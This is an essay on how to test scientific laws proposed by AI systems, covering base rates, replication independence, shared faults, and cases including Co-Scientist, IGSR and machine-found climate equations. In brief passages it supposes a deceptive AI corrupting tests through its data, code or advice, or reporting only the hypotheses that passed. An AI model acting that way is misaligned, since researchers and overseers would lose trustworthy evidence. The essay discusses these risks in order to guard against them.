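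Nobody knows what proportion of AI-generated laws are correct, and it must vary between systems. The cosmology search suggests that 1 in 100 is not absurdly low for formulas chosen only because they fit. At most one of the forty or so formulas that beat the Friedmann equation can be exactly right, although several might be accurate enough for practical use.

The proportion also depends on what the proposer has already discarded. If a system tries 100 false formulas against new data, about ten should pass, and if it reports only those ten, they will look like successful predictions. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would have to enter each hypothesis before starting any simulation or automated experiment. The software could do this automatically, with little extra work. A tester could then see how many hypotheses failed for each one that succeeded.

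### Where checking costs more than finding

Some claims are harder to check than to propose. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a general population. In materials science, according to Bisht and colleagues, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and indicates only indirectly whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

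The measurements required by the sample-size formula can take years when experiments are slow. If each measurement requires a new sample that takes a week to prepare, 42 measurements take about ten months and 1,050 take about twenty years. Several teams could share the work, but only if they have the equipment.

Laws about rare events take many trials to test, even when each trial is quick. Suppose a law predicts that a safety valve fails at most once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 uses would be about 5%. A tester would therefore need about 30,000 uses without a failure to be 95% confident that the valve is as reliable as the law predicts.

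A program can also generate so many claims that it overwhelms testers who could easily have handled one. Google DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues report that laboratories had independently made 736 of them, about 1 in 3,000, by the time the predictions were published. This shows how much faster a program can produce candidates than chemists can test them, but it is little evidence of GNoME's accuracy, because nobody had tried to make most of the other structures.

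Published research has a similar problem. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large public dataset on Americans' health that programs can easily analyse. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes many papers that each use it to link a single factor to a single disease. According to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026), Suchak and colleagues found about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale, caused part of the increase. Many of the papers did not correct for the number of associations a researcher could have tried. At the usual 5% threshold, someone who tests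 twenty nonexistent links can expect one to appear significant by chance. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers have since stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone.

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers correspondingly easier to check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while someone still has to run a better checker on each one. Paper mills can also keep using unreliable systems.

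Ma proposes that researchers publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions with each paper, so that readers do not have to reconstruct the argument from prose. Testers who are given a complete, explicit law already avoid much of that reconstruction, but they still have to make the measurements in the laboratory.

### Google DeepMind on the validation bottleneck

Companies that build AI for science also describe testing as the main constraint. Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) argues that AI agents make ideas abundant while experiments remain slow and expensive. It gives the example of the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible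 explanations and ranked the team's own unpublished one first. The team knew from its years of research that this explanation was correct, which no one could have learned from the list alone.

In another of the essay's examples, Co-Scientist had a much better success rate than 1 in 100. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Three drugs are far too few to estimate a success rate, and a company has an incentive to pick its best cases. But a better generator would reduce the burden on testers. If half of all proposed laws were true, passing the test described above once would raise a law's probability of being true to 90%.

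Google DeepMind wants governments to fund more testing capacity. It proposes that public research bodies rent out bench space and instrument time to people who want to test computational predictions. It also calls for public investment in automated laboratories and suggests running some of them as shared national facilities, the way the US Department of Energy runs its large instruments. It cites the US National Science Foundation's $100 million program for a network of such laboratories as a good start.

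The company would benefit from this spending. It makes Co-Scientist, is investing in automated laboratories and has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. The same essay urges governments to ensure scientists have access to AI agents and to consider larger budgets for them. More public testing capacity would make those agents' output more valuable.

However, others share its diagnosis, including Ma, Bisht and colleagues, and Cory-Wright, an academic at Imperial College London, who makes the case in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. They differ more on the remedy. Ma wants to change how researchers present their claims, while Cory-Wright recommends automated checks, closer links to established theory, and human judgment.

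Bench space that any qualified group can rent would do more for independent replication than an automated laboratory that belongs to the proposer.

### Two opposite conclusions from one health survey

Having AI agents check a claim by reanalysing old data is much cheaper than running a new experiment, but *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) shows that such a check can settle little. Fa and Culjak gave two AI agents the same NHANES data from 2017–2018 and asked about the link between vitamin D in the blood and symptoms of depression, measured by a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

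Fa and Culjak told agent A to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and agent B to find no association. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. Fa and Culjak told agent A to use the survey's statistical weights, which make the sample represent the population, and to adjust for factors such as income, education and body mass. They told agent B to run a simpler analysis without the weights and with few adjustments. If an agent's first analysis didn't produce the assigned result, it could try one more defensible analysis.

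Both agents delivered what they had been asked for:

- Agent A found that the symptom score was 0.045 points lower for every 10 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L) of extra vitamin D. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.068 to −0.023, and the p-value was 0.0006.
- Agent B found that the score was 0.0005 points higher for every 1 nmol/L. The interval ran from −0.0050 to +0.0060, and the p-value was 0.855.

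The two estimates use different units. Expressed per 10 nmol/L, agent B's estimate is +0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060. This interval contains agent A's estimate of −0.045, so the estimates conflict less than the agents' conclusions do. Agent B did not find an association, but that does not show that none exists.

Agent B's test was weak. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.028 points, so an effect as large as agent A's would have been statistically significant only about 36% of the time. Reaching 90% power would have taken roughly four times as many people.

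The experiment is a demonstration on a single question, and the agents did not choose their conclusions freely. But a researcher or an AI system with a preferred answer could follow the same procedure and publish only the one of the two analyses that supports it. Fa and Culjak conclude that without experimental confirmation, the output of such agents is only a hypothesis. They contrast this with software, where an agent can quickly check whether its program works by running tests. Reanalyzing one survey offers no comparable test because it produces no new observations that could contradict the agent.

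If agent A had published its equation, including the adjustments and the population it covers, another group could test that exact equation on people surveyed in a different year. The group could not quietly switch to another analysis if the first one failed. But testing a predicted difference of 0.045 points on a 27-point scale would still require a very large survey.

### How far machines can speed up testing

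AI can also reduce the effort of testing. Fa and Culjak suggest that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort should also try to refute it, which would take just as little. They cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests that could each prove a hypothesis wrong, and limits the overall risk of accepting a false one. In a comparison with PhD-level bioinformaticians, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well in a fraction of the time. So far it has worked only with existing databases.

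Robots can make physical experiments much faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. Each would have taken an estimated half a day by hand, so the system was about 40 times faster. At that rate, a test with 1,050 measurements would take 12 days instead of nearly a year and a half. Other gains in the review are smaller. A robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, and a protein-engineering project that would usually take six to twelve months took six, partly because of shipping delays.

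However, many of the most impressive figures describe searches. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that an automated search for a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into propylene took five weeks, against an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of such laboratories, found that the software typically cut the number of experiments needed to reach a goal by a factor of six. The goal was usually to find the best material or process. The comparison was most often with experiments chosen at random, and many of the comparisons were simulations that reused old data.

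That sixfold saving comes from skipping unpromising experiments while searching for the best result. Someone testing a fixed law isn't searching for a best result, and needs enough measurements to detect an error. Choosing experiments carefully can still reduce that number. If a rival formula predicts almost the same values under most conditions, software can find the conditions where the two predictions differ most. Doubling the difference cuts the number of measurements needed to a quarter.

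Testing may get faster and still fall further behind if finding laws speeds up more. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated in 2025 that general-purpose AI could already make biomedical research about twice as fast. For much more capable future systems, they put the upper limits on the speedup at 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive ones. If both reached those limits, experiments would take four times as long, relative to coming up with ideas, as they did before. The eight senior biomedical researchers they interviewed doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments.

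Some experiments are slow because the processes they measure are slow. Google DeepMind acknowledges that automation cannot make cells grow or chemical reactions finish on demand. Robots could analyse the blood samples from a trial of the bison-and-broccoli diet in an afternoon, but participants would still have to follow the diet for years.

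## What makes a second test independent

Three passed tests can raise a law's probability of being true from 1% to about 90%, but only if no single mistake can affect all three. A *shared fault* is an error common to several tests that makes them agree for the wrong reason. Premise 3 rules out shared faults that come from the proposing system, but laboratories can share others. Even an unlikely shared fault can cancel most of the increase in probability from the extra tests.

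### How much damage a shared fault does

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 proposed laws were true, and the pass rates were 95% for true laws and 10% for false ones. Suppose each law also has a 5% chance of being affected by a fault that lets it pass all three tests, whether or not it is true. The three laboratories might use the same program, which for one law in twenty discards the measurements that disagree with the prediction.

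The fault affects about 495 of the 9,900 false laws, and all of those pass. Only about 9 of the other false laws get through three tests by luck. About 86 true laws pass, as before. That leaves 86 true laws and 504 false ones, so a law that has passed three times has only a 15% chance of being true. The result depends heavily on how likely the fault is:

| Chance of a shared fault | Probability that a law is true after three passes |
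|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 81% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 15% |

A false law passes three sound tests by luck about once in 1,000 tries. If there is a 1% chance that the tests share a fault that lets the law through, it is ten times more likely to pass because of that fault than by luck.

More tests of the same kind don't help. With a 5% fault, if the law also passes at a fourth laboratory using the same program, the chance that the law is true is 14%. If the fourth laboratory instead writes its own program and avoids the fault, a pass raises the chance to 62%.

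Most real faults are narrower than this and let only some laws pass. The inaccurate ruler makes T = 2.04√L look right, though T = 2.20√L would still fail. But if the proposer found its law with a ruler from the same faulty batch, the false law that passes is the one it proposed.

### What two laboratories can have in common

A second laboratory can be separate from the proposer in some respects and not in others. The table lists eight components, with examples from the pendulum. In each row, the two laboratories differ only in the component named.

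| Separate component | An error this can reveal | An error this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A formula that fitted accidents of the first measurements | A short ruler that both sets of measurements relied on |
| Samples | A batch of string that stretches during the swing | A clock that runs slow |
| Instruments | The clock that runs slow | Two rulers marked against the same faulty metre bar |
| Calibration standard | The faulty metre bar | Measuring to the top of the ball instead of its centre |
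| Analysis code | A program that converts feet to metres wrongly | Wrong lengths in the recorded data |
| People | One experimenter's habit of discarding swings that look odd | A mistake in written instructions that everyone follows |
| Funding | Pressure from a sponsor to drop an unwelcome result | An honest mistake |
| AI model | Bad advice that one model gives about the experiment | Bad advice that other models give too |

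A test that is independent in only a few of these respects can still be useful. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three findings in radiation biology by KOSMOS, an AI system that carries out research on its own. It applied new statistical tests, such as comparisons with randomly chosen sets of genes, to the same datasets KOSMOS had analysed. One finding was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. The new analysis was enough to reject the false claim, but it could not have revealed an error in the datasets.

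Which components matter most depends on what the tester is worried about. A deceptive AI system can affect a test only through the data it recorded, the code it wrote, or the advice it gave. It can't alter a metre bar in somebody else's laboratory. Human ambition and habit can spoil a test through the people and the funding, even when the AI system is honest. A test can be strong against one of these dangers and weak against the other, as a recent case from molecular biology shows.

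### An equation for pauses in gene copying

The enzyme RNA polymerase II makes RNA from a gene by moving along the DNA and copying it one letter at a time, often pausing. A method called eNET-seq maps these pauses. A position's pause score is its share of the sequencing reads in a 200-letter window around it.

In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) looked for an equation that predicts this score. In their system, IGSR, a language model suggests terms for the equation and ordinary regression gives each term a weight. The program then calculates how much the error on a separate part of the data would rise without each term, and keeps the most useful terms. The language model is told which terms were kept and suggests new ones.

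One of the equations has twelve terms and a constant. Its inputs include the DNA letters near the pause, how the DNA is packed, and DNA methylation, which means small chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA. Two of the terms contain the methylation signal m:

0.0878 m − 0.2199 ln(1 + m)

If m runs from 0 to 1, this part falls from 0 to about −0.065 as methylation rises, so the equation predicts that methylation reduces pausing. The expression starts to rise again above m = 1.5, so a tester would need to know the scale of m. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether methylation inside genes helps or hinders their activity, so the direction of the effect was not certain in advance.

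Saveliev and colleagues tested IGSR's equations on pause scores from a second biological replicate, a fresh run of the experiment on new cells, without refitting the constants. Averaged over 25 runs of the search, R² (the share of the variation in pause scores that an equation accounts for) was 0.176 on held-out data from the first replicate and 0.142 on the second.

The equations therefore kept about four-fifths of their modest predictive power and left 86% of the variation unexplained. The average squared error fell from 0.0115 to 0.0079 on the new data, even though the equations explained less of the variation. The R² values imply that the scores in the second replicate had about a third less variance, which made them easier to predict closely.

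This was a fair test of fixed equations, but it almost certainly did not include the methylation equation. The errors for two rival methods on the first replicate are identical to those in the paper's main benchmark, whose listed inputs do not include methylation. For methylation, the team instead reran the search on a different replicate. Six of ten runs linked methylation to less pausing, compared with seven of ten on the original data. Finding a pattern again in a new search is weaker evidence than predicting new measurements with a fixed equation.

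The experimenter tested the methylation prediction separately by treating human colorectal cancer cells from the HCT116 line with 5-azacytidine, a drug that strips methylation from DNA. After three days of treatment and two of recovery, eNET-seq mapped about 3,000 pause sites inside genes in the treated cells and a similar number in control cells. Pauses were more frequent and stronger in the treated cells in both biological replicates.

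The p-values were 4.3 × 10⁻⁵² for frequency and 3.5 × 10⁻³³ for strength. P-values this small can only come from comparing many sites or genes. But any fault in a culture affects all the sites or genes measured in it, so for such faults the sample size is two cultures.

Saveliev and colleagues tested only the sign of one effect, though they call the hypothesis confirmed. They did not test the equation's other ten terms, and they report no size for the increase in pausing that could be compared with the predicted 0.065. If the drug was certain to change pausing in some direction, a false equation had about a 50% chance of predicting that direction correctly. Passing such a test multiplies the odds that the equation is true by about 1.9 (95/50), compared with 9.5 for the tests in the earlier calculation.

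The drug is also a possible shared fault. It works by trapping the enzymes that attach methyl groups on the DNA, and cells also build the drug into their RNA. Either effect might hold up the polymerase independently of methylation. The two days of recovery should have reduced these effects but may not have removed them. Both replicates used the drug, so their agreement doesn't rule out this fault. The stated dose of 1 millimolar may also be a misprint, since experiments on cultured cells usually use a few micromolar.

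### How separate were the testers?

David Bentley of the University of Colorado co-wrote the IGSR paper with computer scientists at Cambridge. Nova Fong, also at Colorado, performed all the laboratory experiments, according to the acknowledgements. *The pausing zone and control of RNA polymerase II elongation by Spt5* (Fong, Sheridan and colleagues, 2022) supplied IGSR's original pausing data, and Fong is its first author and Bentley its last. So the person who ran the test was also the lead author of the study behind the training data, and used the same method both times.

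| Component | Second replicate | Drug experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | New pause scores | New |
| Samples | New cells | New cells |
| Instruments | Same method | Same method |
| Calibration standard | Not stated | Not stated |
| Analysis code | The proposers' own | Not stated |
| People | Not stated | From the group behind the training data |
| Funding | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI model | Not needed to evaluate a fixed equation | None mentioned |

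The drug experiment protects fairly well against interference by the AI system. IGSR did not treat the cells or run the sequencing, and the published account mentions no role for it in planning or analysing the test. Even if the language model behind IGSR had been trying to promote a false equation, it would have had no obvious way to make the drug increase pausing.

The experiment is weak as an independent replication because a co-author's laboratory ran it, presumably knowing which result would support the paper. There is no mention of blinding the analyst to which cells had received the drug. A bias in eNET-seq could also have affected both the training data and the test.

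Another laboratory could fix most of this at moderate cost. Since 2002 researchers have had a version of HCT116 in which the genes for two methylating enzymes are disrupted, so a tester could compare cells with and without methylation without using the drug. A different method of mapping pauses would remove the dependence on eNET-seq. Most usefully, the tester could measure how far methylation had fallen, calculate the change in pause score that the equation predicts, and compare both its size and its sign with the observed change.

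Some evidence comes from outside the Colorado laboratory. The equation gives a higher score to pauses at the DNA letter G, and *Conserved DNA sequence features underlie pervasive RNA polymerase pausing* (Gajos, Jasnovidova and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same preference. The data in that paper are independent of IGSR. But IGSR's language model may well have been exposed to reports of the preference before it suggested the term, in which case the agreement is weak evidence that the system can find laws.

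### When the evidence came before the proposal

The same difficulty is central to a better-known case, in which Google's Co-Scientist proposed a hypothesis that matched the unpublished explanation of José Penadés's team. The hypothesis was expressed in words rather than as an equation, but the case raises the question of independence unusually clearly.

The team studies stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs. These can build their own protein shells, as viruses do, but to enter a new cell they need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The team wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had come to exist in several species. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation the team had found, which was that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages and so can enter more kinds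 of host.

Co-Scientist could not have influenced the experiments, because the team had finished them before consulting it. Premise 3 fully holds in that respect. But the evidence may have influenced Co-Scientist's proposal, and people disagree about what the system could have read.

There are good reasons to think Co-Scientist had not seen the answer. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) explains that Penadés's team had held back its results because of a pending patent, and concludes that Co-Scientist could not have known about them. Penadés wondered whether Google had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not. According to New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025), other AI systems failed on the same problem, and Penadés had received no funding from Google.

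But much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the team had published a paper showing that cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and Co-Scientist received that paper. At the time, the researchers believed that a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found the answer simply because it did not share the assumption that had held the team back. Penadés told New Scientist, "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

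These accounts are compatible. The system put the explanation together from parts that were available, although the finished explanation was not. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons it was no surprise that an AI could combine existing information in this way. She also urged caution and described Google's study as more of a showcase.

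The prompt could also have hinted at the answer. According to Horizons, the system received the research question, an introduction and a list of references. People who knew the answer wrote all three. Even if no sentence mentioned tails from other species, a reference list directs a reader to a small part of the literature, and Co-Scientist can also search the web.

Researchers can check for the more obvious leaks. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes asking AI systems to come up with hypotheses that scientists had already published. A language model wrote 20 rephrasings of each human hypothesis, and a program compared the background text with the hypothesis. If any sentence scored above 0.82 for similarity, the researchers discarded that text. This check would catch a question that restates its own answer, but would probably miss a hint in the choice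 of references.

Outsiders also cannot search everything the underlying model learned from. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's argument that nobody can tell real reasoning from memorised examples when training data are hidden.

None of this weakens the biological claim, which rests on the team's own experiments. The match adds no evidence about bacteria, and as a single case it is only limited evidence about how good Co-Scientist's proposals are. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that the team deliberately picked a question it had already answered, since checking new answers might take years. That was sensible, but Gottweis and colleagues write that independent experiments "subsequently verified" all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. This is misleading because the bacterial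 experiments came first, and two of the scientists behind them, Penadés and Tiago Costa, are co-authors of the paper.

A fairer trial would use many unpublished results and count the failures. Mathematicians did something similar in February 2026 with the First Proof challenge, using ten unpublished research problems. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six, the best result. Experimental laboratories could do the same with unpublished findings, as long as someone who doesn't know the answers writes the questions.

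### Two laboratories that use the same AI model

Suppose two unconnected laboratories with accurate rulers ask the same AI model how to test T = 2.04√L, and both follow its advice to measure only to the top of the ball. As in the earlier example, this mistake cancels the error in the law, so both laboratories confirm it. Their tests are not independent, even though they have different people, samples, instruments and funders, because both relied on the same bad advice.

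Using a different model for the second test would help only partly, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Pairs from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, so choosing a model from a different company would reduce shared errors only slightly. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong.

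When at least one of two models got a benchmark question wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. If the models are equally accurate, this implies that when one makes a mistake, the other makes the same mistake roughly a third of the time. If a model has a 5% chance of giving advice that ruins a test, two laboratories using the same model would both receive the same bad advice 5% of the time, and two using different models about 1.7% of the time. If the models' errors were unrelated, the figure would be at most 0.25%. This is only a rough guide, because errors on benchmark questions may not resemble errors in planning experiments.

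Taking the majority answer from many models does not reliably correct errors the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

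Similar training may not fully explain why two models make the same mistake, because some questions have a wrong option that tempts almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing a pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. The distinction matters for the remedy because a human colleague may notice a mistake that comes from how models are trained, but could easily fall for one that would tempt anybody.

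The problem is likely to arise in practice. Google DeepMind is giving independent scientists money and access to Co-Scientist so that they can test hypotheses that AI agents helped to produce. These scientists would do the tests themselves, with instruments separate from the company's, but the company would still be funding them. If they also used Co-Scientist to design or analyse the tests, they would be relying on the company's AI model too. Benchmark scores don't cover the worst case, in which a model deliberately misleads people and another copy of it advises the tester.

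An explicit law makes it easier to keep AI out of the most sensitive step, which is comparing the law's predictions with measurements. A person can calculate how long a pendulum should take to swing a hundred times and check the answer with a stopwatch. A laboratory could still use AI to find suppliers or control equipment, as long as people choose the measuring procedure, write it down before they see any results, and do the final comparison themselves.

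## Machine-found equations that other groups have tested

People usually take up another group's equation to use it, and they often adjust its constants first. The adjusted version may work well where the original fails, so a report of success needs to state which version was tested. The group that discovered an equation for cloud cover published results for both versions.

### An equation for cloud cover

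A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates a single temperature and humidity for each. A box may be 80 kilometres wide, much larger than most clouds, so the model needs a formula to estimate how much of the box they cover. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for a better formula in the output of DYAMOND, a set of global simulations detailed enough to show individual storms. They averaged the output over 80-kilometre boxes and chose five inputs that had proved useful in neural networks. PySR and another symbolic regression program then produced about 600 equations. The team kept those that were accurate, readable and physically sensible. For example, cloud cover should not fall when humidity rises.

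The equation they preferred adds three parts, f = I₁ + I₂ + I₃:

- I₁ = a₁ + a₂(RH − 0.6025) + a₃(T − 257.06) + ½a₄(RH − 0.6025)² + ½a₅(T − 257.06)²(RH − 0.6025)
- I₂ = a₆³(G + 1.5a₇)G²
- I₃ = −1 / (q_c/a₈ + q_i/a₉ + ε)

RH is the relative humidity as a fraction, T is the temperature in kelvins, and G is the rate at which humidity changes with height. The amounts of cloud water and cloud ice, q_c and q_i, are in milligrams per kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. A box with no cloud water or ice has no cloud.

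For a box at 257.06 K with 80% humidity that doesn't change with height, 10 milligrams of cloud water and no ice, the constants that best fitted the simulations give I₁ = 0.75, I₂ = 0 and I₃ = −0.10. These add up to 0.65, so clouds cover 65% of the box.

On simulated data held back from the search, this equation had an R² of 0.94 and a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A neural network with 24 inputs had a typical error of 5 to 6 points. The equation had 11 adjustable constants in the form the program used. It also worked on finer grids without adjustment, and its score rose as the grid boxes shrank from 80 to 20 kilometres.

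Grundner and colleagues then tested the equation on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. With its original constants, the equation had an R² below 0.15, as did all the neural networks and older formulas in the comparison. Grundner and colleagues attributed this to differences in the data, since ERA5 often has more cloud ice and tends to have less cloud water than the simulations.

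Next they refitted the equation to ERA5 data from 100 locations, keeping its form but adjusting its constants. Its typical error was then about 8 percentage points. That is lower than the original 10, but cloud cover also varies less in ERA5. The published figures imply an R² of about 0.83 at most.

### What refitting leaves to test

Refitting would have hidden the error in the constant of the pendulum law T = 2.04√L. A second laboratory that adjusted the constant would have got 2.01, found that the equation matched its pendulums, and perhaps reported a success. But it would have confirmed only that the period grows with the square root of the length.

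A test of an equation's form can be demanding if the equation has only one adjustable constant. In T = a√L, measuring one pendulum fixes a, and any pendulum of a different length can then contradict the law. With more constants, a false equation can fit more measurements, as when the five-constant polynomial matched all five planets. Testing such an equation requires more measurements than it has adjustable constants.

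The extra measurements also need to cover a wide range. Suppose an AI system claims that a pendulum's period follows a straight line, T = a + bL, and a tester refits both constants using pendulums between 0.8 and 1.2 metres long. Within that range, the line is wrong by at most about 0.01 seconds, too little for a person timing single swings to notice. But for a four-metre pendulum, the refitted line predicts a period of 5.0 seconds, while the true period is 4.0 seconds.

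A tester can avoid this trap by refitting on a small part of the new data and testing on the rest. Grundner and colleagues did so with ERA5. They adjusted the constants using one column of air at one moment and then scored the equation on the whole dataset. Over six random choices of column, the median result corresponded to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best neural networks managed about 14. This is good evidence for the form of the equation, because a single column contains very little information about clouds elsewhere on the planet. (With a year of data to adjust to, neural networks with five or six inputs overtook the equation.)

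Whether a refitted equation is still the same law depends on what the proposer claimed about its constants. A laboratory on the Moon would have to replace the pendulum law's 2.01 with about 4.94, but this would not count against the law. The constant is 2π divided by the square root of local gravity, which anyone can measure separately by dropping a weight. If the proposer has explained this, the law already predicts the new constant. But if two groups need different constants for the same situation and neither can explain why, they have two laws with the same form, and at most one of them can be right.

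### The cloud equation in working models

The same team later built its equation into ICON, a global climate model (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, 2025). With the original constants, ICON produced far too much cloud. A program then adjusted 24 constants, 10 in the cloud equation and 14 elsewhere in the model, to bring 11 quantities, such as global rainfall, radiation and cloud cover, within the range of observations.

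Reaching the targets would have been weak evidence for the equation, because there were 24 constants and only 11 targets. Maps of regional cloud cover are a better test, because the program had only one regional target, an area off the west coast of South America. Over 20 simulated years, the error in cloud cover was 76% smaller over the Southern Ocean and 15% smaller worldwide than in a version of ICON that kept its old cloud formula and went through the same tuning.

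The tuning of the other 14 constants might still have favoured the new equation. To check this, Grundner and colleagues put each cloud formula into a model tuned for the other and retuned only the inserted formula's constants. The table gives the errors against observations, in percentage points for cloud cover and watts per square metre for radiation.

| Quantity | Rest of model tuned for | Error with old formula | Error with new equation |
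|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover | Old formula | 11.66 | 9.71 |
| Cloud cover | New equation | 11.59 | 9.87 |
| Reflected sunlight | Old formula | 11.41 | 12.22 |
| Reflected sunlight | New equation | 14.64 | 11.30 |
| Outgoing heat | Old formula | 8.62 | 8.03 |
| Outgoing heat | New equation | 8.16 | 8.34 |

The new equation gives better cloud cover in both settings, so the improvement does not come only from tuning the rest of the model. On each radiation measure, each formula does better in one of the two settings.

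The retuned constants all kept their signs, and those for the change of humidity with height barely changed. But a₁ fell from 0.44 to 0.12, a₃ nearly doubled, and ε fell by 42%. For the box described earlier, the retuned equation gives a cloud cover of 34% instead of 65%. The ICON results therefore support the equation's form but not its published constants. Some of the change probably compensates for errors elsewhere in ICON, in which case another climate model would need different constants.

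Kim and Shin (2026), who have no apparent connection to the German-led team, retuned an equation of this kind for the Korea Meteorological Administration's weather model in *Improving Cloud–Radiation Interaction Simulations with an Observation-Constrained Symbolic-Regression Cloud-Fraction Diagnostic*. They matched cloud observations from the CloudSat satellite with ERA5 data along its path, averaged both to the model's 8-kilometre grid, and used a program to adjust the equation's constants. The retuned equation reduced the model's errors in low and high cloud at low and middle latitudes, and its radiation errors also fell.

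If Kim and Shin tested Grundner's equation, theirs is the most independent test of it so far, with different people, a different model and satellite observations. Grundner's is an obvious candidate, but their conference abstract describes the equation only as a previously developed one from symbolic regression. They also give no figures for the improvement and no score for the equation with its original constants, so the result would support only the equation's form.

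### An equation for ocean eddies

Many ocean models have grids too coarse to properly show eddies, swirling currents 10 to 100 kilometres wide that hold most of the ocean's kinetic energy. These models need a formula for how the missing eddies push the larger currents. In 2020 Zanna and Bolton, in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, derived such a formula from detailed simulations of an idealized, square ocean.

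They averaged the simulated currents over a 30-kilometre grid and calculated the push that this averaging had removed. Their program started with a library of possible terms and repeatedly dropped those whose coefficients were most uncertain. The result for an ocean with many layers depends on three properties of the flow: its rotation ζ, its shearing D and its stretching E. These give the components of a stress:

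- T_xx = κ[½(ζ² + D² + E²) − ζD]
- T_yy = κ[½(ζ² + D² + E²) + ζD]
- T_xy = κζE

The eastward push is the rate at which T_xx changes towards the east plus the rate at which T_xy changes towards the north. The northward push follows in the same way from T_xy and T_yy. With a separate coefficient for each term, the equation accounted for about 70% of the variation in the half of the data that Zanna and Bolton had held back. The coefficients differed by only about 10%, so Zanna and Bolton replaced them all with their average, −8.7 × 10⁸ square metres.

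The magnitude of κ is close to the area of one square of the 30-kilometre grid, 9 × 10⁸ square metres. Later studies therefore set κ to −γ times the area of a grid square, where γ is a dimensionless number near 1. This makes refitting more informative, because the equation predicts how κ should change from one grid to another and leaves only γ to adjust.

In *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization*, Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), including Zanna, put the original equation into MOM6, a more realistic ocean model from a US government laboratory. It produced too much noise at the scale of single grid squares. They fixed this by filtering the stress, replacing the value in each square with a weighted average of that square and its eight neighbours, and repeating this four times in all. In a second version, they also filtered the currents before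 calculating the stress. Both versions gave more accurate currents and energy than existing methods, and one value of γ worked across a range of grids. But filtering changes the form of the equation, so these results support an amended law, not the original.

A separate group, Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), found a more basic weakness. In *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, they ran their own search on simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and convection and obtained the nonlinear gradient model, which researchers can derive on paper by approximating the flow with a Taylor series. Perezhogin and colleagues note that Zanna and Bolton's equation is equivalent to this model in a two-dimensional incompressible fluid.

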